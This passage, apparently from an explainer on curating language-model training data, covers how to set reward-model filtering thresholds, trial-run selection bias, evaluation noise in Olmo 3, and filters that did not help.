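The change is positive if *x* is below 1/4 + *e*/2. In the 10,000-pair example, 8.6% of the filtered pairs are bad, so the next band of scores is worth keeping if fewer than about 29% of its pairs are bad. Of the 3,000 discarded pairs, 47% were bad, well above this limit. The stricter threshold lowered the value of the set because only 14% of the additional 2,800 pairs it removed were bad. A developer could estimate these shares by reading about 50 pairs on each side of a proposed threshold. The true limit may be higher, since the exchange rate probably overstates the harm of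 a partly wrong answer.

Trial training runs are the most direct way to choose a filtering threshold. For *Atla Selene Mini*, Atla had 16 public datasets and suspected that four of the largest varied widely in quality. It scored these four with a reward model, then trained trial models on one dataset at a time to choose each threshold and decide whether to include the filtered dataset. It also compared the selected examples with random samples of the same size, such as 20,000 of each. Filtering helped a great deal on some datasets and much less on others, so a single threshold for all of them would have been a poor choice.

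Choosing the best of several trial runs exaggerates the benefit. If five thresholds are equally good and trial scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of the five will appear about 1.2 points better than average. Retraining at the chosen threshold with a new random seed gives a fairer estimate.

Scores vary even when the same finished model is tested repeatedly. In *Olmo 3*, the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the team developed its 7B model, which helps explain why developers don't test every filter.

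Published pipelines also give a biased picture of what works, because reports normally list only the filters a team kept. *Olmo 3* describes a few that failed. To select long documents, the team tried several filters based on how much a model's predictions depend on distant text. None beat the much simpler rule of removing the fifth of the text that a standard compression program shrinks most and the fifth it shrinks least.
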